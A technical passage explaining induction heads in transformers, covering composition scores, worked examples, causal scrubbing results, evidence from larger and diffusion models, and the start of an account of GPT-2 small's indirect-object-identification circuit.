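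Elhage and colleagues then ran the model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and plotted where these heads attended, weighting each position by the length of its value vector. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. The second-layer heads often attended to an earlier instance of the token that came next. This was easiest to see on names such as "Dursley" and "Potters", which the tokenizer splits into several pieces. They noted that a single well-known paragraph couldn't establish how the heads behave in general.

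The history was probably less orderly than this account. The paper credits Chris Olah with discovering induction heads and says its analysis of small models drew heavily on earlier experiments. Nanda, who joined Anthropic after the discovery, guessed on AXRP that researchers found induction heads early because the heads are easy to see and useful to the model. Text often repeats, and a model that recognises a repeated string of 30 tokens after the first five can predict the other 25 almost perfectly.

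The hypothesis combines the two kinds of head into one algorithm:

1. At every position, the previous-token head copies the identity of the token just before it into some part of the residual stream.
2. The induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from those copies. The score is high at any position whose preceding token is the same as the current one.
3. The induction head attends to that position, and its OV circuit raises the logit of the token there.

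The induction head's keys describe the token one place back, so a query for the current token matches the token that followed its earlier occurrence. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

### A worked example in eight dimensions

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a residual stream of eight dimensions. The first block of four dimensions holds the current token as a one-hot vector. The second block is for the previous token and starts out empty. Writing $I$ for the 4 by 4 identity matrix, $g$ for the previous-token head and $h$ for the induction head, we can choose

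$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^g = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{QK}^h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{OV}^h = \begin{pmatrix} 10I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The previous-token head attends one place back and copies the first block of that position into the second block of the current position. The induction head compares the first block of the current position with the second block of every position and gives a score of 10, which we take to be after scaling, where they match. Its OV matrix copies the attended token, multiplied by 10, into the first block, and the unembedding $W_U = (I \;\; 0)$ reads the first block.

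The text is A B C A. The first position has no previous token, so we leave its second block empty. At the last position, the model computes the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block (current token) | A | B | C | A |
| Second block (previous token) | empty | A | B | C |
| Score from position 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from position 4 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

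The attention to B is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 3)$, or about 0.9999. The induction head therefore adds almost exactly 10 to the logit of B. The embedding of the current token adds only 1 to the logit of A, and all other logits are also far below B's, so the model predicts B with a probability of about 99.98%.

The induction head's ordinary QK table, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, consists entirely of zeros. Anyone who read only this table, as one would in a one-layer model, would conclude that the head attends to all tokens equally. The matching shows up once we include the previous-token head on the key side:

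$$W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g W_E = 10I$$

The composition scores identify the right term. The product $W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g$ has four entries of 10, so its norm is 20. The norms of the separate matrices are 20 and 2, and the K-composition score is $20/(20 \times 2) = 0.5$. The Q- and V-composition scores are both 0, because the induction head's queries and values read only the first block, and the previous-token head writes only to the second.

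Wang's formula gives exactly 0.5 for this perfect match, because the connection uses four equally strong directions. Subtracting the chance level, which is about 0.35 in eight dimensions, leaves a K-composition score of about 0.15. In a stream with more dimensions, the same four-direction match would stand out much more clearly against chance.

### Repeated random tokens

If the hypothesis is right, an induction head should work on any repeated sequence, even a meaningless one. Elhage and colleagues therefore generated a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated it three times, and plotted the attention patterns. From the second repetition onwards, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. If the sequence repeats every 100 tokens, the heads always attend 99 places back, which produces a diagonal stripe in the plot.

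Random tokens are a hard test because the model can't rely on what it learned about language. A one-layer copying head also repeats earlier tokens, but only where its weights make them plausible next tokens, and in a random sequence hardly any pair of neighbouring tokens is plausible. Random sequences are also very unlike the training data, so this test is much stronger evidence than the Harry Potter paragraph.

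It establishes what the heads do, however, and leaves open how they do it. At least one other algorithm would pass. A set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, asks readers to build an induction head by "pointer arithmetic", which means calculating with positions. In the text A B C A, it works like this:

1. At position 4, a first-layer head attends to the earlier A at position 1. It copies the vector that encodes position 1 into the stream at position 4.
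2. A second-layer head uses this vector to form its query, after shifting it forward by one place.
3. The query now matches the position vector at position 2, so the head attends to B and copies it.

The shift is easy to build into the weights if sine and cosine waves encode the position. Each sine and cosine pair represents the position as a point on a circle, and moving forward one token always rotates that point by the same angle. The head's QK matrix can contain that rotation.

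Both algorithms predict B, but pointer arithmetic uses Q-composition with a head that finds duplicates, while the worked example uses K-composition with a previous-token head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both mechanisms and connects the Q-composition one to a model of human memory.

Elhage and colleagues' models couldn't use pointer arithmetic in this form. Their position vectors never entered the values, so no head could copy them elsewhere. Rotary position encoding also keeps position out of the values. The older method of adding position vectors to the token embeddings would allow both algorithms.

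### Matching, copying and the worry about circularity

If the proposed mechanism is correct, the term $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g W_E$ should match each token with itself, and the OV table $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ should copy each token. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, which is the same test Elhage and colleagues used for copying in one-layer models. They plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of its two matrices were, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive.

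"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" considers whether this result was guaranteed, since it checks the K-composition term in heads chosen for their strong K-composition. The result was not guaranteed, because a composition score measures only the size of a product, not which tokens the product matches or whether the match raises or lowers attention.

In the worked example, heads that behave differently can have the same K-composition score. If we change the strength from 10 to −10, the score is still 0.5, but all four eigenvalues are now −10 and the head avoids the token it should copy. We could also keep the strength at 10 and shift the matches by one, so that a current A matches a previous B, a current B matches a previous C, and so on, with a current D matching a previous A. The score is still 0.5, but the eigenvalues are 10, −10, $10i$ and $-10i$, which add up to zero.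 A strong connection could have had any of these patterns, but all the induction heads had the pattern with positive eigenvalues.

The objection applies even less to the OV result, because the composition score used to select the heads doesn't involve the second-layer head's OV matrix. But the eigenvalue test still shows matching and copying only on average.

### How much do longer paths matter?

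The account so far leaves out virtual attention heads. No single one had looked important, but with 12 heads in each layer there are 144 of them, and together they could still matter. Elhage and colleagues wanted to test this by ablation. The difficulty is that a virtual head exists only in the expanded equations, so there is no single activation to set to zero. They solved the problem by running the model several times:

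1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path from embedding to unembedding remains. Record the loss, which is the average prediction error.
3. Run it again with the same fixed patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Because the heads in step 2 had read only the embeddings, the logits now include the direct path and all paths through a single head. Record the loss.
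4. Run it once more, this time adding the outputs saved in step 3. This brings in paths through two heads. In a two-layer model there are no longer paths, so the loss is the same as in the original model.

The drop in loss at each step shows how much it helps to allow paths through one more head. Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. They also divided the single-head paths by layer and concluded that the second-layer heads were the most worth studying.

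The first layer can still be important, because the analysis keeps the attention patterns fixed, and they already include the effects of Q- and K-composition. In the worked example, the previous-token head writes to a block that the unembedding doesn't read, so its own path to the logits contributes nothing. Yet without that head, the induction head would have no keys to match. The analysis shows that V-composition matters little in this model, but it doesn't measure the other two kinds. Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of the algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition.

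### Virtual attention heads

Elhage and colleagues thought that virtual heads might matter more in larger models. A virtual head has its own attention pattern, $A^h A^g$, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$. If heads $g$ and $h$ both attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. They often saw previous-token heads but not heads that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already do this. In principle, composition could also combine "the subject of the sentence" and "the previous clause" into "the subject of the previous clause".

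Virtual heads could also be useful for small tasks. An ordinary head has one attention pattern and typically 64 dimensions for moving information, far more than a model needs to track whether a text is in the past tense. One of the exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread builds a smaller alternative from two previous-token heads with four dimensions each. The later head uses three of its dimensions for the previous token and one for information the earlier head has already moved. Together, the heads use seven of their eight dimensions to look one token back and the other to look two tokens back.

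GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 ordinary heads and 9,504 possible virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers. But Wang found that V-composition is usually weak there too. It was at least two standard deviations below the chance level for 65% of the pairs and at least two above it for 25%. For K-composition, 34% were that far below and 55% that far above. Wang found a similar lack of V-composition in six other models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and has no explanation for it. These figures come from the weights alone, so they measure how well each pair could pass information on, not how much the model uses that connection.

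### The error in the composition diagram

After publishing the paper, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software behind their diagram of composition scores. They had written a library to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. One of its shortcuts was to swap $AB$ for the smaller product $BA$, as in the eigenvalue test. The library used the same shortcut for the Frobenius norm, where it doesn't hold. A small example is

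$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All the eigenvalues of both products are zero, but the norm of $AB$ is 0 and the norm of $BA$ is 1.

For K-composition, the numerator should have been the norm of $(W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h W_O^g W_V^g$. The library moved one or more matrices from one end of the product to the other, and computed one of these instead:

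$$\lVert W_K^h W_O^g W_V^g (W_Q^h)^\top \rVert_F \quad \text{or} \quad \lVert W_V^g (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h W_O^g \rVert_F$$

Both contain the product $W_V^g (W_Q^h)^\top$, which compares what the first-layer head copies with what the second-layer head's queries read. A high value therefore requires both K-composition and a second-layer query that reads the same kind of information the first-layer head moved. Induction heads meet both conditions, since the previous-token head copies token identities and the induction head's query contains a token identity. Because of the bug, the measure detected induction heads well and filtered out most other composition.

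The worked example shows the filtering. The previous-token head and the induction head score 0.5 with either formula. Now suppose a different second-layer head compares the token before the current position with the token before each earlier position, so that its queries and keys both read the second block. This head depends on the previous-token head for its keys as much as the induction head does, and the correct K-composition score is again 0.5. The faulty formula gives 0 because this head's queries don't read the block that the previous-token head copies from.

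The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads. It also shows additional composition, mainly between two of the induction heads and another first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the claim that this model's only composition was with a single first-layer head was wrong. Nanda said on AXRP that the broader claim, that small two-layer models often use only K-composition, was "probably just wrong". The bug affected only that diagram. The random-token test doesn't use composition scores, and the shortcut is valid for the eigenvalue test.

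Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that even a correctly calculated score gives the most weight to the directions a head amplifies most, so a few dominant directions can hide how much the two heads share overall. The score can also change substantially when researchers apply standard simplifications to the weights before analysing them. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the strength of each direction and measures only how much the two subspaces overlap. In the worked example, it would compare the four dimensions that the previous-token head writes to with the four that the induction head's keys read, and give the maximum value of 4.

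They tried both measures on a publicly available two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads. The projection kernel was high between each of these heads and the strongest induction head, and low for the other pairs they compared. The composition score was high for only one of the two, and noisier for the other pairs. Wang prefers to keep the weighting, because a strongly amplified direction carries more of the signal. Using the composition score on GPT-2 small, Wang found that the same previous-token head ranks as the top source of K-composition for all five induction heads. So the score can find the main connection in a larger model, but a low score is weak evidence that two heads don't interact.

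Composition scores can also show how a circuit develops. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition scores as a small model trains. Two of the model's first-layer heads become previous-token heads. In the later stages of training, the scores between the future induction heads and the other first-layer heads fall.

### How much of the behaviour does the simple mechanism explain?

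Elhage and colleagues had shown that the proposed mechanism is present in the weights, but they hadn't measured how much of the induction heads' usefulness it accounts for. Researchers at Redwood Research measured this in a different two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from running the model on another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict just as well as before.

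They first identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from attention patterns. They then tested the model on passages of web text ending in a token after which induction tends to help. The model's average loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of both induction heads with outputs from an unrelated text. The difference of 0.053 is the induction heads' contribution, and a complete explanation should recover all of it.

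The simple mechanism makes a separate claim about each input to the induction heads. Values and queries should depend only on token embeddings, and keys only on what the previous-token head copied from one place back. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together. They then allowed the induction heads progressively more information from the first layer:

| Information the induction heads receive | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
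|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the simple mechanism needs | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| As above, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| As above, with four first-layer heads attending normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The percentages are shares of the 0.053 recovered. The simple mechanism recovers only 35%, and its weakest part is the claim about queries. The induction heads in this model evidently use Q-composition as well as K-composition.

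One likely reason is that matching several tokens is more reliable than matching one. "Dursley" splits into " D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears a second time, the token before it is " D" again, which makes "ley" much more likely to follow. To use this, the induction head has to compare the token before its own position with the token two places before the one it attends to. Using the first of these requires Q-composition. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that induction heads in other two-layer models match further back in this way.

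The four heads in the last row are the previous-token head and three heads that often attend to the current token or earlier copies of it. Attending to a copy has almost the same effect as attending to the current token, because copies of a token have the same embedding in the first layer. To check this, the researchers computed the queries as if the three heads always attended to the current token. With the keys as in the third row, this recovered 97% for the queries and 86% overall. The 86% is slightly less than 91%, but the hypothesis is more specific because it fixes what the three heads attend to instead of letting them run as usual.

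## Induction heads in larger language models

The two-layer model in the previous section had no MLP layers and kept position out of the residual stream. Most language models in use have MLP layers, and many have biases or rotary position encoding, all of which complicate multiplying the weights together. Researchers can remove some of these complications exactly and others approximately. MLP layers are the hardest to deal with and the main reason work on larger models relies less on weights and more on running the model.

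### Preparing a real model's weights

Normalisation comes first, because a head never reads the raw stream. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by a trained scale $\gamma$ and adds a trained shift $\beta$. Only the division is nonlinear. Let $C$ be the matrix that subtracts the average, and $D_\gamma$ the diagonal matrix of scales. A layer that multiplies the normalised vector by $W$ and adds a bias $b$ then computes

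$$W\left(D_\gamma \frac{C x}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W D_\gamma C)\, x + (W\beta + b)$$

So we can replace $W$ by $W D_\gamma C$ and $b$ by $W\beta + b$ without changing any output, which is called folding. After folding, the normalisation only divides by one number per position, $\sigma$. The current position's $\sigma$ still makes the whole attention pattern sharper or flatter, and each earlier position's $\sigma$ rescales that position's attention score.

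Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, removed the division as well. They trained small attention-only models with LayerNorm, replaced every $\sigma$ with a constant estimated from training data, folded the result into the neighbouring matrices and trained the models a little longer to recover the lost performance. The two-layer models predicted text as well as before, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 117.2 instead of 117.5. However, the two-layer models' score for completing repeated sequences fell from 4.13 to 3.67, while the three-layer models' score rose from 4.47 to 4.64. The converted model is therefore similar but not identical to the original, and a mechanism found in one may work slightly differently in the other.

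Biases are easier. If a head adds $b_Q$ to its queries and $b_K$ to its keys, and $x$ now stands for the normalised vector, the attention score before scaling is

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^\top W_K\, x_j + \text{terms without } x_j$$

The terms without $x_j$ are the same for every attended position, so softmax cancels them. The key bias appears only in these terms, so it has no effect. The query bias gives some tokens higher attention scores than others, whatever the current token is. Attention weights sum to one, so the value bias adds the same vector $W_O b_V$ at every position, and we can move it into the output bias.

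Rotary position encoding changes the QK product itself. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair $k$ by an angle $\theta_k$ for every token of position. When the attended token lies $n$ places back, the two rotations partly cancel and leave

$$W_{QK}(n) = \sum_k \big(\cos(n\theta_k)\, A_k + \sin(n\theta_k)\, B_k\big)$$

$A_k$ is the product of the two query rows and two key rows for pair $k$, and $B_k$ is the same product with a quarter-turn inserted between them. A head with 64 dimensions has 32 such pairs. The matrices for each pair are fixed, and only their mixture changes with distance. In the original design, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so its contribution can change sign from one token to the next. A previous-token head can use such pairs to pick out a distance. The slowest pairs hardly turn over hundreds of tokens, which suits an induction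 head, since it has to detect a match wherever it occurs. With rotation, the key bias also no longer cancels, because its effect depends on distance.

No comparable rewriting exists for MLP layers. The product $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g W_E$, which showed the matching in the two-layer model, still describes the direct route from the embeddings through head $g$ to the keys of head $h$. But in a deep model, several MLP layers may have changed the token's vector before either head reads it, and the product leaves out every route through those layers.

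### Defining induction heads by what they do

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers, so in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* they defined these heads by their behaviour, which they could measure in any model. They hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they meant the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They analysed 34 transformers at Anthropic, including small models with one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and six larger models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

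They gave each head two scores, both based on random tokens:

- For the prefix-matching score, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times. The score is the average attention that the head gives to the token an induction head should attend to, the one that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- For the copying score, they multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix and measured how much of the increase in logits went to the attended token, compared with the other tokens in the sequence. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

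An induction head scores well on both copying and prefix matching. In the small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could compare these scores with the weights. The copying score correlated well with the eigenvalue score of the head's OV matrix, and the prefix-matching score with the sum of the eigenvalues of the QK term that runs through previous-token heads.

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of induction heads that work by the pointer arithmetic described in the previous section. The two scores do not distinguish these heads from ones that rely on a previous-token head.

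### An abrupt change in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Somewhere between 1 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss briefly fell faster, causing a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

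Predictions for repeated text changed most. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Two things that appear together may have a common cause. The models might, for instance, have learned at this point to combine layers in general, and induction heads could be only one of the results. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head $h$ mix the key at every position with the key one place back:

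$$k_j^h \leftarrow s^h k_j^h + (1 - s^h)\, k_{j-1}^h$$

The model learns $s^h$, a number between 0 and 1, during training. This modification lets a head match on the preceding token without help from a previous-token head. With it, one-layer models also went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the abrupt change, but other mechanisms could still contribute to it in large models.

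Ablation gave the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model once to record its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and one head's output set to zero. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. With MLP layers the result is harder to interpret, because removing a head can disturb neurons that have nothing to do with its normal job. They did no ablations on the six larger models, which would have been expensive. Their own assessment of the evidence was as follows:

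| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads cause most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also looked at what individual induction heads in the largest model do on ordinary tasks. One head helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word whose translation should come next. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also had high prefix-matching scores on random tokens (0.85 and 0.94). Olsson and colleagues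 suggested that these heads perform the usual matching and copying on more abstract features, so that "similar to A" replaces "identical to A", but they could not check this in the weights. The translation head's copying score was only 0.20, and they guessed that later layers process its output further.

### Testing the simple account

Ablation can show that an induction head matters, but not how it works. The previous section described a stricter test on a two-layer attention-only model, using the method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The simple mechanism recovered only 35% of the induction heads' contribution to the loss, and the most specific refinement recovered 86%. These figures cover only tokens after which induction tends to help, and the researchers report lower figures over all tokens.

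Part of the missing 14% came from the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. For example, the tokenizer splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and in "I’ve" the head attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". After "a" it tends to attend two tokens back. In an appendix, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a few rules of this kind to sort positions into typical and atypical ones. The researchers then replaced the head's attention at each position only with its attention at another position of the same type, which brought the total to 89%. They call the rules clearly incomplete because quite different exceptions are grouped together.

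The simple account does better on a less strict test. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. When the previous-token head attended only to the previous token, the model recovered 99% of the loss it would incur without that head. For the induction head, Scherlis used a simple pattern that attended to the token after an exact match and to the first token of the text. This recovered about 65%, and taking two-token matches into account added another 10%. The test does not check how the head computes its pattern, whereas causal scrubbing also restricts which information the computation can use.

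### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

In-context learning also has a more common meaning, few-shot learning, in which a user gives a model a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model applies the pattern to a new word. Olsson and colleagues chose the broader meaning because it didn't depend on a selection of tasks. They measured it by subtracting the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50. After the abrupt change, this difference is about 0.4 nats for both a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models are much better at using context. Most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removes it.

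Another type of head seems to matter more for few-shot learning. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads whose output on a few-shot prompt represents the task. If researchers average this output over many prompts for one task and add the average to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often performs the task anyway. In GPT-J, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, but some do not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

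In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated random tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. However, the top function-vector heads were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores are related.

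This correlation can distort ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. Induction heads were about as important as function-vector heads only in the smallest model.

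The older measure, which compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from what each group measured. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are selected for their effect on few-shot answers, whereas induction heads are selected only for their attention on random text. Yin and Steinhardt selected and tested the heads on different tasks, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

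Induction heads may help function-vector heads develop. In the seven Pythia models, a family with public training checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suspect that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Distinguishing these explanations would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

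Copying may also involve two mechanisms. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. Concept heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and handle tasks such as translating single words. Models need token heads to copy nonsense, and when Feucht and colleagues removed these heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. This fits poorly with the idea that ordinary induction heads always do the abstract matching. However, Olsson and colleagues' translation head did both literal copying and abstract matching, so the division between the two types may not be strict.

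### Induction in both directions

Diffusion language models can be used to test whether induction depends on reading from left to right. Catruna and Radoi studied a kind that starts from text with some words replaced by mask tokens and fills them in over several steps. Each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Masking raises a problem for the usual circuit, in which an induction head forms its query from the current token. At a masked position that token is hidden, and every mask has the same embedding.

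Catruna and Radoi trained attention-only diffusion models with one, two and three layers, along with ordinary models of the same design. They repeated a sequence of 256 random tokens, masked some tokens in one copy, and measured how much the repetition raised the log-probability of the correct tokens. The gain was near zero in one-layer models. In two-layer diffusion models, it was 4.13 nats when the unmasked copy came first and 4.07 when it came second, so the order of the copies made almost no difference.

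In the first layer, one head attends to the token before the mask and another to the token after it. Each writes information about its token into the residual stream. A group of four or five heads in the second layer then attends to a position in the other copy with the same neighbour, and copies the token there. Catruna and Radoi checked the first step by ablation in six converted models without LayerNorm. Replacing the previous-token head's output with its average lowered the score by 2.07 to 3.30 nats, and doing the same to the next-token head lowered it by 1.62 to 3.30 nats. The full scores were between 3.5 and 4.9 nats. The two drops sometimes add up to more than the full score because both ablations disrupt the same copying step.

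They also expanded the attention score between the mask and the answer into a sum of terms, as in the previous section, each pairing a component of the query with a component of the key. The expansion is exact because the converted models have no LayerNorm. In every induction head they selected, the largest term had the same first-layer head on both the query and key sides, either the previous-token head or the next-token head. This term contributed 2.7 to 8.3 to the score, and every other term less than 2.4. Since softmax exponentiates scores, a contribution of 2.7 alone gives a matching position about 15 times the attention weight of an otherwise identical one. The circuit thus uses Q-composition and K-composition together, whereas the simple mechanism in ordinary models needs only K-composition.

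This decomposition combines weights with activations from a run, whereas Catruna and Radoi read the copying step from the weights alone. The OV table of a typical induction head showed a clear diagonal for a random sample of 26 tokens, but across the whole vocabulary, only about one token in five gave its largest boost to itself.

An experiment with conflicting evidence tested how the two pathways interact. One source passage had a matching left neighbour and supported answer A, while another had a matching right neighbour and supported answer B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probabilities. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

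Access to tokens on both sides of the mask also explains why the diffusion models sometimes outperform ordinary ones. When the only nearby tokens visible were the four to the left of the mask, the two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23 nats, compared with 3.46 for ordinary models. With four visible on each side, the diffusion models scored 4.39 nats. Whether larger diffusion models with MLP layers use the same circuit is still an open question.

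### Searching the weights for connected heads

In models with hundreds of heads, it would help to know from the weights which ones work together. The previous section introduced two measures for this, the composition score and the projection kernel of Yamagiwa and colleagues. To define the kernel exactly, suppose the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space an earlier head writes to, and those of $U'$ span the space that a later head's queries, keys or values read. The kernel is

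$$\lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_k \cos^2 \theta_k$$

where the $\theta_k$ are the angles between the two spaces, taken in pairs from the best-aligned directions to the worst. For heads with 64 dimensions it runs from 0, when the spaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they coincide. Two random 64-dimensional spaces in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream would score about 5.3. Two heads that share 64 equally strong directions get the maximum, although their composition score is only 0.125.

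In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree on most pairs of heads but not on the strongest ones. Their rank correlation over all pairs is between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on whether queries, keys or values are considered, but it falls to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. A researcher who follows up only the highest scores would therefore study different heads with each measure.

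To find out which ranking is more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues used the 36 heads, out of the model's 144, that earlier work had labelled. These were previous-token heads, induction heads and others from a circuit for choosing names, described in the next section. The researchers ranked all pairs of heads in different layers and scored from 0 to 1 how well the top of each ranking picked out the labelled heads. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25.

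| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

The composition score did best on keys, where it was designed to find the link between previous-token and induction heads. The kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in two other models, with 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B. For values in GPT-2 small, however, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity beat both, scoring above 0.4. The test also counts a pair of heads as a mistake if nobody has labelled them yet, even when the connection is real.

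Yamagiwa and colleagues also found, using the kernel, a head that nobody had labelled in the name circuit. Head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero) had strong connections to many earlier and later heads. They guessed from this that it mostly attends to its own position and passes on what it reads there, and its attention patterns confirmed the guess. The residual stream already carries information forward, and they have not explained why the model also needs such a head.

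The kernel misses some known connections, including those from induction heads to the keys of later heads in the name circuit. It also leaves out MLP layers, and Yamagiwa and colleagues tested it only on models below a billion parameters. In many newer models, several heads share the same key and value matrices, so ranking heads by how much they receive from earlier ones produces ties.

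## The circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name

Many of the labelled heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues used to test their measure come from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small fills in the missing name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Their evidence comes mostly from running the model with altered activations, and partly from its weights. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found directions in the weights through which some of the same heads communicate.

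### The task and the comparison prompts

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. In each prompt, one name occurs twice and the other once, and either can come first. In what follows, John is the repeated name and Mary the answer. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

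They also wrote comparison prompts from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer is correct. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over comparison prompts from the same template. This keeps what those prompts share, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name occurred twice.

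### Path patching

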